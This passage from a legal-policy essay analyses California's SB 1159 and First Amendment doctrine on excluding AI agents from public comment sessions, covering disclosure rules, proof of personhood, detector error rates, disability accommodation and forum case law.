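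Enforcement depends on finding the person responsible. At a hearing on SB 1159 on 24 March 2026, Senator Roger Niello asked how the bill would stop a person who hired a Chinese firm to flood a city with AI text, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026). Cabaldon answered that the bill had nothing to enforce, because it only relieved agencies of any duty to treat a bot as a human being. (The Legislature added section 8319 later.) Gabriela Fasio of the Sierra Club told the same hearing that the campaigns so far had involved a consultant and a contract, but that anyone can now launch an agent without leaving such a trail. The difficulty of finding operators is a sound objection to relying on punishment alone, but it also applies to a ban on AI agents, since an operator abroad can ignore either rule.

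### Requiring machines to identify themselves

A 2018 California law has required some bots to identify themselves since 2019, but it covers only sales and elections. According to the Senate privacy committee's analysis of SB 1159, a "bot" is an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A broader bill, AB 410, would require bots to identify themselves before dealing with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked. It was in the Senate Appropriations Committee in April 2026.

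In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), one of the first articles on bots and the First Amendment, Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo examined laws that require bots to disclose that they are bots. They found that enforcing such a law can threaten anonymity, even though the law itself doesn't stop a bot from saying anything or reveal who runs it. Someone accused of running an unlabelled bot can clear themselves only by showing that a person operates the account, which may mean revealing who that person is. Lamo and Calo also argued that disclosure laws fit their goals badly, because people can deceive just as well without bots, and that censors could later use the systems built to find and label bots. They advised legislators to target particular harms and to remember that bots can also inform, entertain and criticise.

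A disclosure duty also compels speech, which the Supreme Court usually treats with the same suspicion as censorship. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their past collections had reached charities. A lighter test applies to factual disclosures in commercial advertising, but in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court refused to apply it to a notice about state-funded abortions that California required in licensed pregnancy centres.

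Other parts of the case law favour a short disclosure to a public body. The Court added in *Riley* that a state could still require fundraisers to reveal that they were professionals, which is quite close to requiring an agent to reveal that it is software. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it upheld a law that made paid lobbyists disclose who was paying them, because members of Congress need to be able to judge the pressures they face. *Citizens United*, which struck down limits on corporate political spending, upheld disclosure rules for that spending by 8-1. In a limited public forum, a council's rules need only be reasonable and viewpoint-neutral. A rule requiring an agent to name its operator would very probably be upheld, at least if the operator is an organisation.

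It is harder to decide what the disclosure should say. In case A, the agent could begin by saying that an AI system wrote the comment for the property owners' association and that nobody there has read it. This would take ten seconds and give the council most of the information it needs. The label "AI-generated" would mislead the council in case B, where a resident has read and approved every word, and would misstate who wrote the words in case C. A better rule would require disclosure when no person has approved the comment, because listeners would otherwise assume that someone had.

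Disclosure doesn't help with volume, since ten honest agents could identify themselves and still take all ten of Austin's speaking slots. It also wouldn't restore the sign of effort that Cabaldon says officials rely on, because 20,000 truthfully labelled emails would still be just as easy to send. People who think these are the main harms will find rules against deception too narrow. Defenders of those rules can reply that a cap on comments per person or organisation would address volume without mentioning AI.

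### Proof that a speaker is human

Governments that do not trust speakers to disclose can ask for proof, such as a sign-in form, an identity document or an online test. This is the most effective of the three tools against forged names, but it also raises the most constitutional problems, because Americans have a right to speak anonymously.

The main case is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax to people attending a public meeting at a middle school. Nobody suggested that her leaflet was false, but some copies were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 because its election law required the author's name and address. The Supreme Court held that the law violated the First Amendment. Ohio had an interest in preventing fraud, but it already prohibited false statements directly, and the naming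 rule applied even to leaflets that were true.

*Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) involved an Ohio village that required door-to-door canvassers to give their names to the mayor's office to get a permit. The village said it wanted to prevent fraud and crime. The Court struck the rule down as applied to religious and political canvassing, noting that a criminal could register under a false name because the village did not verify anyone's identity. Washington State's online sign-in form did not verify identity either. Rules like these discourage honest people who are shy about giving their names, but do little to stop someone willing to give a false one.

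Neither case involved a public comment session, and neither gives residents a right to address a council on their own terms. The Court has also accepted naming rules where a signature has legal force. *Doe v. Reed* (2010) held that Washington State could generally publish the names on referendum petitions, partly because publication helps expose forged signatures. A "con" entry on a bill is more like a petition signature than a leaflet because its only function is to be counted, so a state has a good argument for checking it. That argument is weaker for a three-minute speech, which can be judged on its merits whoever gives it.

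The timing of a name requirement also matters. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Court struck down a Colorado rule that people collecting petition signatures wear name badges. It contrasted the badge with an affidavit that the collectors filed later, which did not expose them to hostility while they talked to voters. A council could likewise verify a speaker's identity privately and let the speaker use another name at the microphone.

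California law leaves less room for identity checks. The Brown Act bars local bodies from requiring people to register their names to attend a meeting. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group that monitors surveillance, told legislators that commenters also need not give a name or address and may use an alias. If so, a California city clerk may not ask callers for identification to find out which are bots, even though the clerk may lawfully disregard bots.

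Several methods don't rely on names. CAPTCHAs are the cheapest and probably the least useful. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes software that solved all the image puzzles in a widely used version, and today's agents are far more capable. Washington's sign-in page had a CAPTCHA and still received false names. CAPTCHAs can also keep out blind residents and the agent in case B, even though its resident has a right to comment.

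Another method is to email each commenter a link and count the comment only after someone clicks it. The South Coast district contacted some of the supposed senders, but only after the comments had been submitted. Requiring the click beforehand would have stopped most forgeries that used real addresses, and it would let people keep their pseudonyms. It would not stop an operator who creates 20,000 email accounts.

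Biometric systems are meant to close that gap. Cabaldon told the March hearing about a Californian company whose technology can establish that someone is human without identifying them, though he did not endorse it. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a general version. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a real person and gives them one digital credential. The holder uses it to open one account with each service, under a different pseudonym each time, and neither the service nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms to the person. A council that accepted such credentials could limit everyone to one slot without learning any names. But residents would have to trust the issuer, and anyone without a credential would lose the chance to speak. A credential also cannot show that its holder wrote the comment, since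 the holder could give the credential to an agent. That would be fine in case B, but in case A it would let one member of the association vouch for text that no one had read.

A simpler approach for most councils would be to ask every caller or commenter whether a person has approved the comment, without asking for a name. If an AI system answered falsely, its operator would violate section 8319, and the violation would be easier to prove than violations are now because the false answer would be on the record.

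### The objections of Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition

Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, a group that litigates for press freedom and open government, were the only organisations on record opposing SB 1159. They made three arguments in their letters, which predate the June 2026 amendments protecting people's own use of AI. Those amendments partly answered one of the arguments.

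The strongest argument is that officials will misuse the power to decide who is human. Oakland Privacy wrote that Californians should not have to worry that the newest response to speech the government dislikes is "you're not human, you're an AI", a line quoted in the Senate committee's analysis. The First Amendment Coalition feared that a city could declare a person an AI and then ignore their records request or leave their comment out of the record. Their worry has grounds, since Bossier City's council interrupted a critic under a ban on personal remarks. A rule against AI would give such a council a neutral-sounding, technical reason to interrupt critics.

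This kind of abuse would be hard to prove. A resident whom the clerk disconnected for criticising the mayor would have to show that the clerk did not believe the voice was synthetic. The best evidence would be that the clerk let similar-sounding supporters of the mayor speak, which would require recordings and a good number of callers. A resident cut off by an honest mistake would face different problems. Cities are liable under section 1983 for their own policies and customs, not for every employee's error, and the clerk could claim immunity on the ground that no court had yet settled the law. A city with a written policy of removing suspected AI callers would be easier to sue than one whose clerk acted alone.

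Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares asked at the March hearing whether a city that wrongly screened out a human's comment could be violating that person's First Amendment rights. Cabaldon called it one of the central questions. "If you get it right 99% of the time," he asked, "what happens to the 1%?" He spoke of working on recourse for the person an agency overlooked and a safe harbour for cities that act in good faith, but the version the governor signed contains neither.

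The two groups also argued that officials would have to question people to enforce the distinction. Oakland Privacy pointed out that legitimate campaigns send thousands of bulk emails, that some bulk emails were fraudulent long before AI, and that an agency could not tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones without invading commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition predicted that agencies would "interrogate records requesters and members of the public", which would deter people from taking part. Officials would deter a lot of people by demanding drafts, chat logs or proof of identity, but very few by asking whether they approved the comment.

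They also argued that the bill was unnecessary. The Public Records Act already lets agencies ask people to narrow requests that are too broad or burdensome, and clerks have long coped with residents who speak on every agenda item. This argument is convincing for records requests, where the burden comes from the work each one requires, whoever sent it, but less so for comments, because an agency has no equivalent power to ask 20,000 commenters to narrow their remarks.

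The First Amendment Coalition raised a problem that the amendments may not have fixed. Reporters and researchers often send the same request to many agencies to find out how common a practice is, and an AI tool could draft and file those requests. SB 1159 protects people's own use of AI only at an ordinary human volume. California has 58 counties and more than 480 cities, so a reporter who writes to all of them is doing ordinary journalism but exceeds that volume. A newspaper filing in its own name is also not a natural person. An agency should still have to answer the newspaper, because the company remains a "person" in the text on GovBuddy and sent the request itself, but a reluctant agency could use the wording to argue that it doesn't have to.

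### How often detectors are wrong

Officials who don't want to question commenters may prefer software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Such software has a false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts it labels as AI, and a false-negative rate, which is the share of AI texts it labels as human.

Early detectors were poor. OpenAI's, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within six months. Commercial products have improved greatly since. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three of them and one open-source detector on passages of several kinds and lengths. The commercial products did better than the open-source one, and the best, Pangram, had false-positive and false-negative rates near zero, even on passages under 50 words and on text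 that other software had altered to seem human. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text.

A council shouldn't read too much into that result. Jabarian and Imas tested the detectors on output from AI models that companies have since replaced, and a detector has to keep up with each new generation. They also compared human-written text with machine-written text, but many comments mix the two. They observed that a detector may struggle to separate a permitted use, such as correcting grammar, from a forbidden one.

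Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations when people write most of the comments. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments, 950 from people and 50 from AI, and its detector catches 90% of the AI comments, or 45.

| False-positive rate | Human comments wrongly flagged | AI comments flagged | Share of flagged comments that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 5 | 45 | about 10% |
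| 1% | about 10 | 45 | about 17% |
| 5% | about 48 | 45 | about 51% |

If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human comments, a flagged comment is slightly more likely to come from a person than from a machine, even though the detector is right about 95% of the time. If it wrongly flags 1%, its vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate on human writing, but it would still keep about ten residents from being heard.

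The arithmetic changes if nearly all the comments are automated. Cabaldon asked listeners at the March hearing to imagine a small town that receives 30,000 bot comments and three or four real ones two days before a vote. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have about a 4% chance of flagging at least one of four real comments. But if it caught 90% of the AI text, it would still miss 3,000 automated comments. The town could use such a detector to decide what to read first, as long as somebody later looked through the rest.

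Voices are harder to judge. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. The leading open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of trained forensic analysts. A clerk without software is in a worse position, since Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025) that listeners recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

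Even a perfect detector would not tell a California agency whether a person had approved a comment, so it could not distinguish case B, where someone did, from case A, where nobody did. Under SB 1159, a resident may have a model write a comment and then submit it as the resident's own, so all 45 correctly flagged comments in the example could be lawful.

### What SB 1159's verification tool can find

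SB 1159 refers agencies to the verification tools required by California's AI Transparency Act, not to detectors of this kind. The Legislature revised that act through SB 1000, signed on the same day. Under the text reproduced by CalMatters (2026), these tools look for a hidden marker that AI companies must embed in the images, video and audio their systems produce, where technically feasible. The marker gives the company's name, the system and the date. The tools check for this marker rather than estimating anything from how a voice sounds.

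To use the tool on a suspicious caller, a clerk would have to record the call, upload the recording and try the tools of the companies whose systems might have made the voice, which is slow for a three-minute speaking slot. The marker would also have to survive the phone line. SB 1000's author conceded that some markers do not yet withstand compression or added noise, according to *SB 1000* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Phone calls usually involve both. A missing marker therefore does not show that a caller is human, and the operators with the most to hide are the most likely to use software that adds none.

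A marker doesn't prove that the content is fake, either. The staff analysis describes how someone can feed a genuine image or video into an AI system and get back the same content with a marker added. An opponent could do this to a critic's recorded testimony and send the result to the clerk. The tool does not cover text, and the analysis notes that standards for marking text are much less settled than those for images and video.

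### Speech devices, disability law and second languages

In case C, a good detector would correctly label the voice of the resident's speech device synthetic, but an official would be wrong to conclude that no person was speaking. Disability Rights California told the Assembly committee that AI voice tools replace natural speech for people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy. It warned that labelling the tools' output could misrepresent words a human wrote and reveal the speaker's disability.

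SB 1000 addressed this by exempting AI systems designed primarily as assistive technology from the marker requirement until January 2029. During that time, the verification tool will often find nothing in case C. From 2029, the marker must indicate whether the system is primarily assistive. A clerk who runs a recording through the tool may then learn that a resident probably has a disability, which the resident did not have to tell the city. The exemption also doesn't cover people who use an ordinary commercial voice generator because it sounds more like them, so their comments carry the same marker as a marketing video.

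Federal law protects the resident more strongly than either California statute. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids state and local governments to exclude people from public services and programmes, including public meetings, because of a disability. Justice Department regulations require governments to communicate as effectively with disabled members of the public as with everyone else, and to give primary consideration to the communication aid the person requests. A city can refuse only if it can show that the aid would fundamentally alter the programme or impose an undue burden, and letting a resident's device talk for three minutes does neither. The act applies to limited and designated public forums alike, so the resident wouldn't need to win an argument about forum doctrine.

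This makes a flat ban on synthetic voices risky for any city. Sugar Land's rule has no written exception for assistive devices. The city could still grant one on request, and if it refused, it would very probably lose a legal challenge. It would do better to write the exception into the rule, because a resident who uses such a device may read the rule and stay home.

If there is an exception, a clerk needs a way to tell who qualifies. The Justice Department faced a similar problem with Segways and other powered devices that some disabled people use to get around. Its regulations forbid officials to ask about the nature or extent of a person's disability, but allow them to ask for a credible assurance that the person needs the device because of one. A council could ask for even less, only that residents confirm the words are their own. They could answer through their communication device,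 and nobody would have to discuss a diagnosis.

People who use AI to write in a second language have a weaker legal position. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul, Mao and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-written, while they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. They tended to flag plain, predictable wording. When ChatGPT rewrote the exam essays with a richer vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%, so using AI made the essays less likely to be labelled as AI-written.

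The leading commercial detectors are probably much fairer now, but an agency that bought a cheap one could still repeat this error. If 100 of the 950 human comments in the example came from people writing in a second language, detectors like those Liang and colleagues tested would flag about 61 of them. These residents would have no claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids national origin discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, but private plaintiffs have had to prove intent since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), and an agency's poor choice of software does not prove it.

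State law helps them more. SB 1159 protects a person's own use of AI whether or not the person is disabled, and the Brown Act already gives speakers who use a translator at least twice the usual time. A resident who speaks Vietnamese into a phone that repeats each sentence in English is also using a translator. Under Sugar Land's rule, officials could tell that resident to put the phone away but let a neighbour with a human interpreter continue.

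## Whether a public meeting may choose who speaks

If the agent in case A says what it is and whom it speaks for, takes one slot and finishes within three minutes, a rule against deception would not cover it. The council may still want to refuse it because its members think public speaking time is for people.

The association will say that the comment is its own protected speech. Even if a court agrees, the council can win by showing that a government may choose who speaks in its own proceedings. The Supreme Court has often let governments choose, but it has been much less willing to once a government has invited everyone to speak.

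### Forums open to some speakers

In *Perry Education Association v. Perry Local Educators' Association* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 5-4 that a school board in Perry Township, Indiana, could let one teachers' union use the schools' internal mail and deny a rival union the same access. Teachers had elected the first union to bargain for them, and its contract with the board gave it use of the mail system. The Court reasoned that the system was a nonpublic forum, which allows "distinctions in access on the basis of subject matter and speaker identity". The rival could still use bulletin boards, meeting rooms and the US mail.

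The rival union also argued that the board had taken sides on labour relations. The Court saw no sign that the board meant to discourage one view, and thought access depended on each union's status. A rule can therefore hurt one side and still be viewpoint-neutral. The association in case A might complain that a humans-only rule most burdens small groups whose members work in the evening. Under *Perry*, that complaint would fail without evidence that the council wanted to exclude the association's opinion.

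*Cornelius v. NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund* (1985) shows how much such evidence can matter. The federal government ran a charity drive among its employees and admitted only charities that provided health and welfare services directly, which excluded legal defence funds and political advocacy groups. The Court treated the drive as a nonpublic forum, found the government's reasons plausible, and said that a government need not wait for trouble before it limits access. But it sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the government had in fact excluded the groups because it disliked their views. A city could therefore cite *Cornelius* to defend a rule against AI callers even if it had never had one. If the council adopted the rule the week after agents began criticising the mayor, though, the association could cite the same case to argue that a court should examine the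 council's motives.

Arkansas's public television network left an independent candidate, Ralph Forbes, out of a congressional debate. In *Arkansas Educational Television Commission v. Forbes* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the decision because the network had picked the participants one by one and had omitted Forbes for his lack of public support, not his opinions. The Court added that strict scrutiny applies if a government opens a forum generally to a class of speakers and then excludes someone who belongs to that class. Judge Abudu quoted this warning in the Eleventh Circuit's Homestead case. A comment session that anyone can join by signing a sheet is closer to that situation than to a debate with invited candidates.

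*Perry*, *Cornelius* and *Forbes* help a city most if it has been selective about who may speak from the start. *Citizens United* weighs against limits based on a speaker's identity, but it concerned election spending, not access to a government proceeding.

### Government's freedom not to listen

The Arkansas State Highway Commission considered a grievance only if the employee submitted the written complaint personally, and it ignored complaints that the union filed for its members. In *Smith v. Arkansas State Highway Employees* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this did not violate the First Amendment. Employees could join the union, speak and petition without being punished by the commission, and the commission was free to ignore the union. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, objecting that the Court had decided the question without a full hearing.

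The Court applied the same idea to policymaking in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight*. Minnesota required its public colleges to "meet and confer" with their faculty about policy, but only through the union's chosen representatives. Twenty instructors who had not joined the union sued and lost 6-3. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that legislatures often pass bills without hearings and that officials take advice from whomever they choose. She thought government would probably grind to a halt if the Constitution dictated whom they had to hear. The instructors could still write to the state board or talk to their college presidents, and many did.

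Under *Smith* and *Knight*, a council has a great deal of freedom in how it treats AI agents. It could consult only a panel of human residents. Its members could leave the association's AI-written letters unopened. Unless a statute requires public comment, the council could stop taking it altogether.

But O'Connor also distinguished the instructors' claim from the one in *Perry*. The instructors wanted the government's own attention, while the rival union in *Perry* wanted to use government property to reach other people. A public comment session involves both. Council members may constitutionally ignore an agent while it speaks. But if the clerk hangs up, the residents in the room can't hear the agent, and *Knight* does not justify that. O'Connor also stressed that the meet-and-confer sessions had never been open to the public, so Minnesota had not closed an open forum to some speakers.

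The First Amendment separately protects "the right of the people" to petition the government for a redress of grievances. Supporters and opponents of exclusion can both invoke this Petition Clause. Cabaldon presented SB 1159 to a Senate committee as a way to protect Californians' right to "engage and petition their government", according to CalMatters. He was concerned that automated systems would flood the channels people use. The words "the people" also suggest that software has no right to petition. The association does have that right, but under *Smith* and *Knight* it does not include a right to have its petitions answered, or even read. The clause does protect people from punishment for petitioning. A mayor who never opens the association's letters has not violated it, but a city that fined the association or held up its members' building permits because of the letters very probably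 would have.

### Residents, taxpayers and voters

The city council of Cocoa, Florida, could set aside up to thirty minutes of a meeting for residents and taxpayers to raise any subject of public interest. It could vote not to hear anyone else, with some exceptions, such as city water customers speaking about water. Clarence Rowe, a nonresident who often came to meetings, sued after the mayor twice limited him to matters such as agenda items. In *Rowe v. City of Cocoa* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule. The court thought a city could reasonably reserve speaking time for people with "a direct stake in the business of the city", and it noted that where people live does not depend on their opinions.

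The court in *Rowe* used the stricter test that the Eleventh Circuit discarded in 2024. A rule that passed the harder test should pass the easier one, so the result is more secure. But Rowe challenged only the text of the rule, and he could still speak on agenda items. A flat ban on AI agents would exclude the association's agent even when its subject was on the agenda.

In the First Circuit's *Curnin v. Town of Egremont* (2007), the people who wanted to speak had a much larger stake. Miriam and Thomas Curnin owned a house and about 120 acres in Egremont, Massachusetts, and paid taxes there, but they were registered to vote in Larchmont, New York. Egremont had about 1,000 people and made its laws at a town meeting, where every registered voter could speak and vote. In 2005 the voters decided 100-67 not to let nonvoters speak about a proposed sewer. The Curnins asked a court to order the town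 to let them speak.

The First Circuit rejected the Curnins' claim because the voters at a town meeting are legislators, and nobody else has a right to address a legislature while it deliberates. Forum doctrine does not apply to a deliberating legislature, so the court did not have to decide whether Egremont's rule was reasonable in light of a forum's purpose. It accepted that the moderator could choose which nonvoters to recognise, although courts are suspicious of such discretion in a public forum. It also noted that the Curnins could speak at meetings of the town's board of selectmen, write to the newspaper or send mailings to voters.

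The court distinguished *Curnin* from cases in which officials had silenced people during a public comment period, so the decision would not justify a humans-only rule for public comment. The decision would let any council bar agents, along with everyone else, from speaking while the members debate and vote.

Cocoa and Egremont both turned away people who wanted to speak, which may support a government's power to turn away software too. But Cocoa chose its speakers by their connection to the city, and a humans-only rule ignores that connection. It would keep out an agent sent by a lifelong resident and admit a visitor from another state.

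### The teacher in Madison

The main decision against excluding speakers from an open meeting is *Madison School District v. Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission* (1976). In late 1971 the Madison school board was negotiating with the teachers' union, which wanted all teachers to pay union dues whether or not they were members. On 6 December, 300 to 400 teachers came to a public board meeting to support the union. During the public comment period, after the union's president had spoken, Al Holmquist, a nonunion teacher, spoke for about two and a half minutes and read a petition asking the board to postpone the dues question until an impartial committee could study it.

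The union complained that the board had negotiated with someone other than the union. The state's employment relations commission agreed and ordered the board not to let teachers speak on bargaining matters unless they represented the union. All nine justices voted to overturn the order. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Holmquist had not offered to bargain and that any citizen could have told the board the same things. He added that once a board has opened a meeting to the public, it is hard to justify excluding the teachers, who are "most vitally concerned". He called giving one side a monopoly on expressing its views to the government "the antithesis of constitutional guarantees". The order was invalid even though nonunion teachers could still publish their views elsewhere.

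The decision has limits that matter for AI agents. Burger noted that public bodies may confine their meetings to specified subjects or meet in private. The Madison board had also been willing to hear Holmquist, but the state ordered it to stop. A state law requiring councils to refuse AI agents would resemble that order more than a council's own rule would. SB 1159 contains no such requirement, so a California council may still choose to hear an agent. The Wisconsin order also silenced one side of a dispute, whereas a humans-only rule leaves people on both sides free to speak.

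One part of Burger's reasoning does bear directly on SB 1159. The Wisconsin courts had classified Holmquist's speech as "negotiating", but Burger replied that "calling a thing by a name does not make it so", so the state's label did not determine whether it had restricted speech. Similarly, the California Legislature may decide who counts as a person under the Brown Act, but its definition does not determine whether a clerk who hangs up on the agent has restricted the association's speech.

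The best argument for applying *Rowe* and not *Madison* is that a humans-only rule still lets anyone who can come or call in person speak as a citizen. Burger's concern in *Madison* was with teachers who had lost that chance. The association could rely on his remark that any citizen could have made Holmquist's points, since the same is true of its agent's arguments about apartments. But the order stopped Holmquist from addressing the board on the subject at all, while the association's members can all come to the microphone.

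### When a limit is reasonable

In a limited public forum, whether a humans-only rule is reasonable depends on the purpose of the session, which cities rarely write down. An agent that has read every traffic study may help more than most residents if the city wants information, but the agent in case A contributes little if the city wants to hear from people who will live with the decision.

*Managing Civility in Public Comment Sessions at Town Council Meetings* (Johnson, 2026) takes a rationale for regulating these sessions from the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who used the town meeting as a model for free speech. He thought the aim was for everything worth saying to be said, and that the hearers' minds mattered more than the speakers' words. This could favour an agent with a new point about sewer capacity over a resident who repeats what nine others have said. But Meiklejohn was describing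 citizens who govern themselves, and a city could fairly reply that it wants to hear from them, not their software.

According to Wilson, courts generally let the government define the purpose, and they have accepted the dignity and efficiency of proceedings as legitimate aims. SB 1159's stated aims include "preventing automated systems from displacing genuine human participation" (text on GovBuddy). That aim applies very well to a session with ten slots, but less well to a sparsely attended meeting where the association's agent displaces nobody. Cabaldon says that AI-generated requests and comments already overwhelm small local governments, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026). That burden would be a good reason to limit written submissions, but it is a weaker reason to limit speakers, because a clerk can end a three-minute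 speech on time whoever is giving it.

A reasonable purpose is not enough if officials cannot apply the rule consistently. Minnesota prohibited voters from wearing a "political" badge, button or other insignia in a polling place. Days before the 2010 election, the state issued guidance extending the ban to material about any issue that might influence voting and anything promoting a group with recognisable political views. Election judges, the officials who run polling places, decided what was political. Andrew Cilek said election judges turned him away for wearing a "Please I.D. Me" button and a Tea Party T-shirt.

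In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's ban on political apparel at polling places by 7-2. The Court agreed that the state could keep campaigning out of a polling place, which is a nonpublic forum, but required "some sensible basis for distinguishing what may come in from what must stay out". To apply the state's guidance fairly, an election judge would have had to remember the position of every candidate and party on every issue. The Court accepted that officials need some discretion, but said that "objective, workable standards" must guide it, because an official's own politics might otherwise affect what he or she finds political.

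A rule that "only natural persons may address the council" is objective when speakers come to the podium, because the clerk can see them. Over the phone, the clerk has to guess from the sound of a voice, which invites honest mistakes and the kind of abuse that Oakland Privacy feared. The rule could therefore be reasonable for speakers in the room but unreasonable for callers. Asking every caller whether a person has approved the comment would largely solve the problem.

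SB 1159 defines AI broadly enough to cover the agent in case A and also software that removes background noise from a video call, captions a meeting or translates a sentence. A city that borrowed the definition and banned any "use of artificial intelligence" to address the council would ban many ordinary calls, and its clerk would enforce the rule only against callers who sounded odd. SB 1159 avoids this by excluding AI systems as participants while letting people use them. For example, if a resident who is ill at home appears through a wheeled robot with a screen, the resident is the participant and the robot is equipment.

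SB 1159's condition that people use AI at a volume "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation" is harder to apply. Suppose a council has thirty items on its agenda, and a resident uses an AI system to prepare and deliver comments on twelve of them. Most residents never speak at a meeting, so even one comment is more than the average resident makes, but twelve may be normal among the few who speak at every meeting. SB 1159 does not specify which comparison the clerk should make, or whether to count by meeting or by year. It also would not apply this limit to a neighbour who made twelve comments without AI.

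This condition has some of the faults that got Minnesota's ban struck down, since the outcome would depend on what the clerk considers normal for a resident, and perhaps on whether the clerk finds the resident annoying. California's position is stronger because SB 1159 attaches no penalty to commenting too often, whereas Minnesota voters risked a civil penalty or prosecution for a petty misdemeanour. Courts also apply the word "reasonable" in many areas of law without much trouble. The condition would probably survive a challenge to its text, but a clerk who cut the resident off at the sixth comment might well lose in court. A city can avoid the problem by setting a number, such as one comment per speaker per item, and applying it to everyone.

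### The humans-only rule in each kind of forum

The rule "only natural persons may address the council" still lets companies and associations take part, because they can send a human representative. Similar rules could appear in many other settings. If a court accepts that the agent's comment is the association's speech, it would probably treat these rules as follows.

| Where the agent tries to speak | Test | Probable result |
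|---|---|---|
| While a council or town meeting debates and votes | None, because forum doctrine does not apply | Rule stands |
| A closed staff meeting or advisory panel | At most, reasonable and viewpoint-neutral | Rule stands |
| A comment session confined to city business or to residents | Reasonable and viewpoint-neutral | Rule stands if the clerk can apply it consistently |
| A comment session open to anyone on any subject | Strict scrutiny | Rule falls, unless it turns the session into a limited forum |
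| A sidewalk or park | Strict or intermediate scrutiny | Rule falls |
| Replies on an official's social media page | Depends on the official's authority and how open the page is | Uncertain |

In a limited forum, the city has a strong case because its rule does not have to be the best one available. A judge might think it wiser to cap each organisation at one speaker or to let agents use slots that nobody wants, but the association could not win on that ground. It would need to show bias, inconsistent enforcement or a rule that the clerk made up on the spot. The Eleventh Circuit noted that governments must respect the boundaries they have set for their own forums, so a council whose published rules invite "any person" to speak should change those rules before it starts refusing agents.

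State law may prevent even that. Texas requires local bodies to let "each member of the public" address them on agenda items and bars them from prohibiting public criticism. Johnson counts Texas among only three states that guarantee a right to comment, but California and Illinois also have such statutes. Texas has no equivalent of SB 1159, so a court there would have to decide what "member of the public" ordinarily means. The phrase probably would not include software, but the association could argue that it or its members qualify.

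If the session is a designated forum, a total ban on AI agents would probably fail strict scrutiny. Preserving speaking time for residents may be a compelling interest, but the city could do that by calling human speakers first and taking agents if time remains. Requiring disclosure would address confusion about who is speaking. Under both rules, the association's agent could still speak at a half-empty meeting.

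A city could argue that by admitting only natural persons, its council has limited the class of speakers and so created a limited forum, where the rule needs only to be reasonable. This is uncomfortably circular, since a city could justify any exclusion by redefining the forum as open to everyone except the people excluded. It would also make the warning in *Forbes* meaningless. But Judge Abudu found the Supreme Court's definitions of designated and limited forums almost identical on this point, and a city can close a designated forum and open a narrower one at any time. A court would be more likely to accept the argument from a council that had adopted the rule openly in advance and applied it to agents regardless of their viewpoint.

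On a sidewalk, the government loses most of these advantages. Suppose the association parks a small robot outside city hall to tell passers-by why apartments would be bad for the neighbourhood. The audience is the public, so *Knight* and *Smith* do not apply, and the city did not open the sidewalk for a limited purpose. Whether a court treated a ban on robot speakers as a limit on who may speak or as a rule about equipment, the ban would burden far more speech than necessary, because the city could address blocked paths and noise directly. A general ban on leaving unattended machines on the sidewalk would be much safer legally, because it would apply equally to delivery robots and the association could still send a person with leaflets.

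On social media pages, the first question under *Lindke v. Freed* is whether the official acted with government authority, because the First Amendment restricts only such acts. If an AI agent replies to a mayor's holiday photographs and the mayor deletes the reply, the agent's operator therefore has no claim. The operator may have a claim if the mayor deletes the agent's comment on an official rezoning notice that invites comments.

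The Supreme Court did not decide in *Lindke* what kind of forum such a page is. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that the replies to President Trump's Twitter account were a designated public forum, but the Supreme Court vacated that judgment in 2021 because Trump had left office. If a court took the same view of the mayor's page, deleting a disclosed agent's single reply under a humans-only rule would be hard to defend, because replies do not use up limited meeting time. A thousand replies would bury everyone else's, but the mayor could prevent that with a limit on repeated posts that applies to everyone. The mayor has more freedom if the page confines comments to residents' questions, and can switch comments off altogether. Blocking the operator's account is riskier than deleting one reply. The Court noted in *Lindke* that blocking on Facebook covers the whole page, so an official who blocks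 someone over personal posts may also shut that person out of official ones.

### When a resident is behind the agent

The residency cases do not support excluding the comment in case B. *Rowe* allows a city to prefer people with a direct stake, and the resident has one. A court applying *Rowe* should ask whose comment it is, and this one is the resident's. It should not matter if the agent belongs to a company in another state, since a resident's lawyer may also live elsewhere.

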